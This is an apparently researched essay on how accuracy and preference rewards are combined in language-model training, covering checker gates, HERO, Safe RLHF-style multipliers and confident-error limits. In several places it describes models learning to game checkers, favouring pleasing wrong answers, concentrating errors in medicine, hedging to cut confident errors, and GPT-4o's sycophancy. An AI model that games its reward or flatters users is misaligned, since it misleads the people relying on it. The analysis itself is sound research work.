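A gate's reliability depends on the accuracy of its checker. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) tested several checkers on 750 answers to mathematics problems whose solutions are hard to compare automatically. Three rule-based programs accepted almost no wrong answers but recognised only 10.1%, 38.6% and 68.4% of the right ones. One could fail to match a correct list whose items were in a different order.

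If such a check wrongly rejects the correct and pleasing answer about antibiotics but accepts the plain one, their rewards become 0 and 1.4, and training moves the model away from its best answer. If this happens regularly, the model learns to write in whatever form the checker recognises. There are usually more acceptable ways to state a fact in prose than to write a number, so factual checks may well have the same problem.

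For a single answer, wrongly accepting it is worse than wrongly rejecting it. If the check accepts the pleasing wrong answer, that answer earns 1.9, the highest reward of the three. Tao and colleagues also tried using a reward model as the checker. At its most lenient setting, it accepted 91.7% of right answers and 46.4% of wrong ones. At those rates, the plain correct answer in the example would still earn more on average than the wrong one (1.28 against 0.88), but in many individual groups the model would learn to favour the wrong answer.

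A gate also provides no training signal when every answer fails, because all the rewards are 0 and so is every advantage. *DSPO* (2025), a paper on training for search, reports that groups in which all answers succeed or all fail are common in search tasks. Strict checkers create more groups in which all fail. If the check accepts only 10.1% of right answers and its errors are independent, it will reject both correct answers in the example about 81% of the time.

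HERO, by Tao and colleagues, uses the reward model's scores to rank the answers within each group. It rescales the scores so that answers that fail score between $-\alpha$ and $+\alpha$, and answers that pass score between $1-\beta$ and $1+\beta$. With both constants at 0.1, every passing answer scores at least 0.9 and every failing one at most 0.1. If all the answers fail, the model can still learn from the differences in their scores.

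On hard-to-check mathematics, HERO raised Qwen3 4B's score to 66.3, against 57.1 for training with the rule-based checker alone and 54.6 with the reward model alone. But that reward model was built to judge mathematics, so a higher score for a failed answer often meant that it was nearly right, or right in a form the checker missed. A preference score has no such connection to the truth. If all the answers to a question about antibiotics were wrong, HERO with a preference score would reward the most pleasing one. The original version of GRPO would turn even the 0.1 margin into a full-sized update, because it divides by the spread of the scores in the group. Credit for "I don't know" is a safer way to create differences in groups with no correct answer, provided that the model sometimes says it.

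### Setting a minimum for accuracy

The third method maximises average preference on condition that average accuracy stays at or above a minimum $m$. In practice, the training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[p] + \lambda\left(\mathbb{E}[a] - m\right)$$

and adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ as it goes:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(m - \bar a)\right)$$

where $\bar a$ is the accuracy of recent answers and $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. When accuracy is too low, $\lambda$ rises and accuracy counts for more. When accuracy is above the minimum, $\lambda$ falls.

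Suppose the minimum is 90%, $\eta$ is 0.1 and the model produces only the pleasing wrong answer and the plain correct one. With $\lambda$ at 0, the wrong answer scores higher, so the model drifts towards it. If accuracy stayed at 40%, each update would add 0.05 to $\lambda$. After ten updates $\lambda$ would reach 0.5, where the two answers tie, and any further rise would put the correct answer ahead. The answers tie at the same point under the weighted sum, because a $\lambda$ of 0.5 is equivalent to a weight of two-thirds on preference. The constraint therefore works as a weighted sum whose weights are adjusted during training. If the model also produces the correct and pleasing answer, that answer beats the wrong one once $\lambda$ passes 0.1, so accuracy needs much less weight.

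Unlike the gate, the constraint allows some errors. A model that chooses the wrong answer 10% of the time meets the 90% minimum, and its average preference rises from 0.40 to 0.45. Over many questions, training would tend to concentrate those errors in the subject where people most prefer false answers, which could be medicine. A developer can limit this by setting a separate minimum for each subject. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the general form, with one objective to maximise and a threshold for each of the others. But if a model can't reach its minimum, $\lambda$ keeps rising until preference has little effect on training.

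The method comes from work on harmful answers. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University (2023) trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then maximised helpfulness while keeping harm below a limit. They first defined the limit for each answer, but found this hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited average harm instead. The antibiotics example allows some errors because its limit also applies to the average.

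Safe RLHF compared a multiplier on harm that changes during training with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4 still judged the results worse than the multiplier's. The paper tested no weights between 1 and 2, so a well-chosen fixed weight might have come closer. Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses on the paper's test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The multiplier can't explain the whole drop, because each round also brought new preference data, and the later rounds added prompts from people trying to provoke harmful answers.

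Asking raters to judge each quality separately may be just as useful for accuracy. In one study, raters agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on harm when they judged the two separately, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. A developer could likewise ask raters which answer is better supported and, separately, which they would rather read.

A constraint can also limit how much approval a model is trained to earn. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a 2023 method by Moskovitz and colleagues that first finds the reward-model score beyond which real quality no longer improves. The model is then trained to reach that score, rather than the highest possible one, while staying close to its starting point.

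Setting a minimum in the training objective does not guarantee that the model will meet it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal assurance that the finished model will meet its limit. In Li and colleagues' experiments on mathematics and programming, constrained training also substantially reduced correctness.

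### Limiting confident errors

*Deliberative Searcher* (2026) applies adaptive multipliers to the reliability of a model that searches for its answers. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes a model trained with the same approach. The model thinks, searches and reads in turn, and updates a confidence score as it finds evidence. Training sets a lower bound on a score based on that confidence, and an algorithm adjusts the reward weights during training to help the model meet that bound.

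In *Deliberative Searcher*, confident errors by the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 54% to 2%. A confident error is a wrong answer that the model presents as certain, so the rate can fall without any improvement in accuracy. For example, a model that gets 54 of 100 questions wrong and presents every answer as certain could cut its confident errors to 2 by expressing doubt about 52 of the wrong answers. It could also lower the rate by expressing doubt about every answer, including the correct ones. The reduction is valuable to a reader who acts only on confident answers, but a model could reach 2% while becoming less accurate.

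The constraint also applies to the model's confidence, not to how much raters like its answers. The result supports using adaptive multipliers to train for reliability, but it doesn't show whether they would keep a preference reward from reducing accuracy.

### What developers disclose

OpenAI has named the signals it trains on, including correctness and whether users like an answer, but it has not published their weights or the formula that combines them. Its early assessment was that the changes in the GPT-4o update had weakened the primary reward, which suggests a weighted sum but does not confirm one. A factual gate might not have prevented the update's sycophancy, since praise for a bad business plan can pass a check for false claims.

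Meta's researchers published the weights for their experiment with heart reactions, but none of the three rewards was a separate reward for factual accuracy. Each reward also had its own prompts, so the researchers did not use the weights to combine scores for the same answer.

The training evidence discussed so far for Anthropic and Google comes from older systems, Claude 2 and GopherCite, and doesn't show how the companies balance accuracy and preference in their current products. The evidence for Perplexity covers only what its Sonar models cite, and different reward mixes or a different search tool could produce the same citations.

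The full formulas come from research models such as DR Tulu and DeepRubric, whose developers published the weights on rubrics, citations, searching and format. Outsiders can therefore retrain these models with a gate or a constraint instead of the sum and measure the difference.
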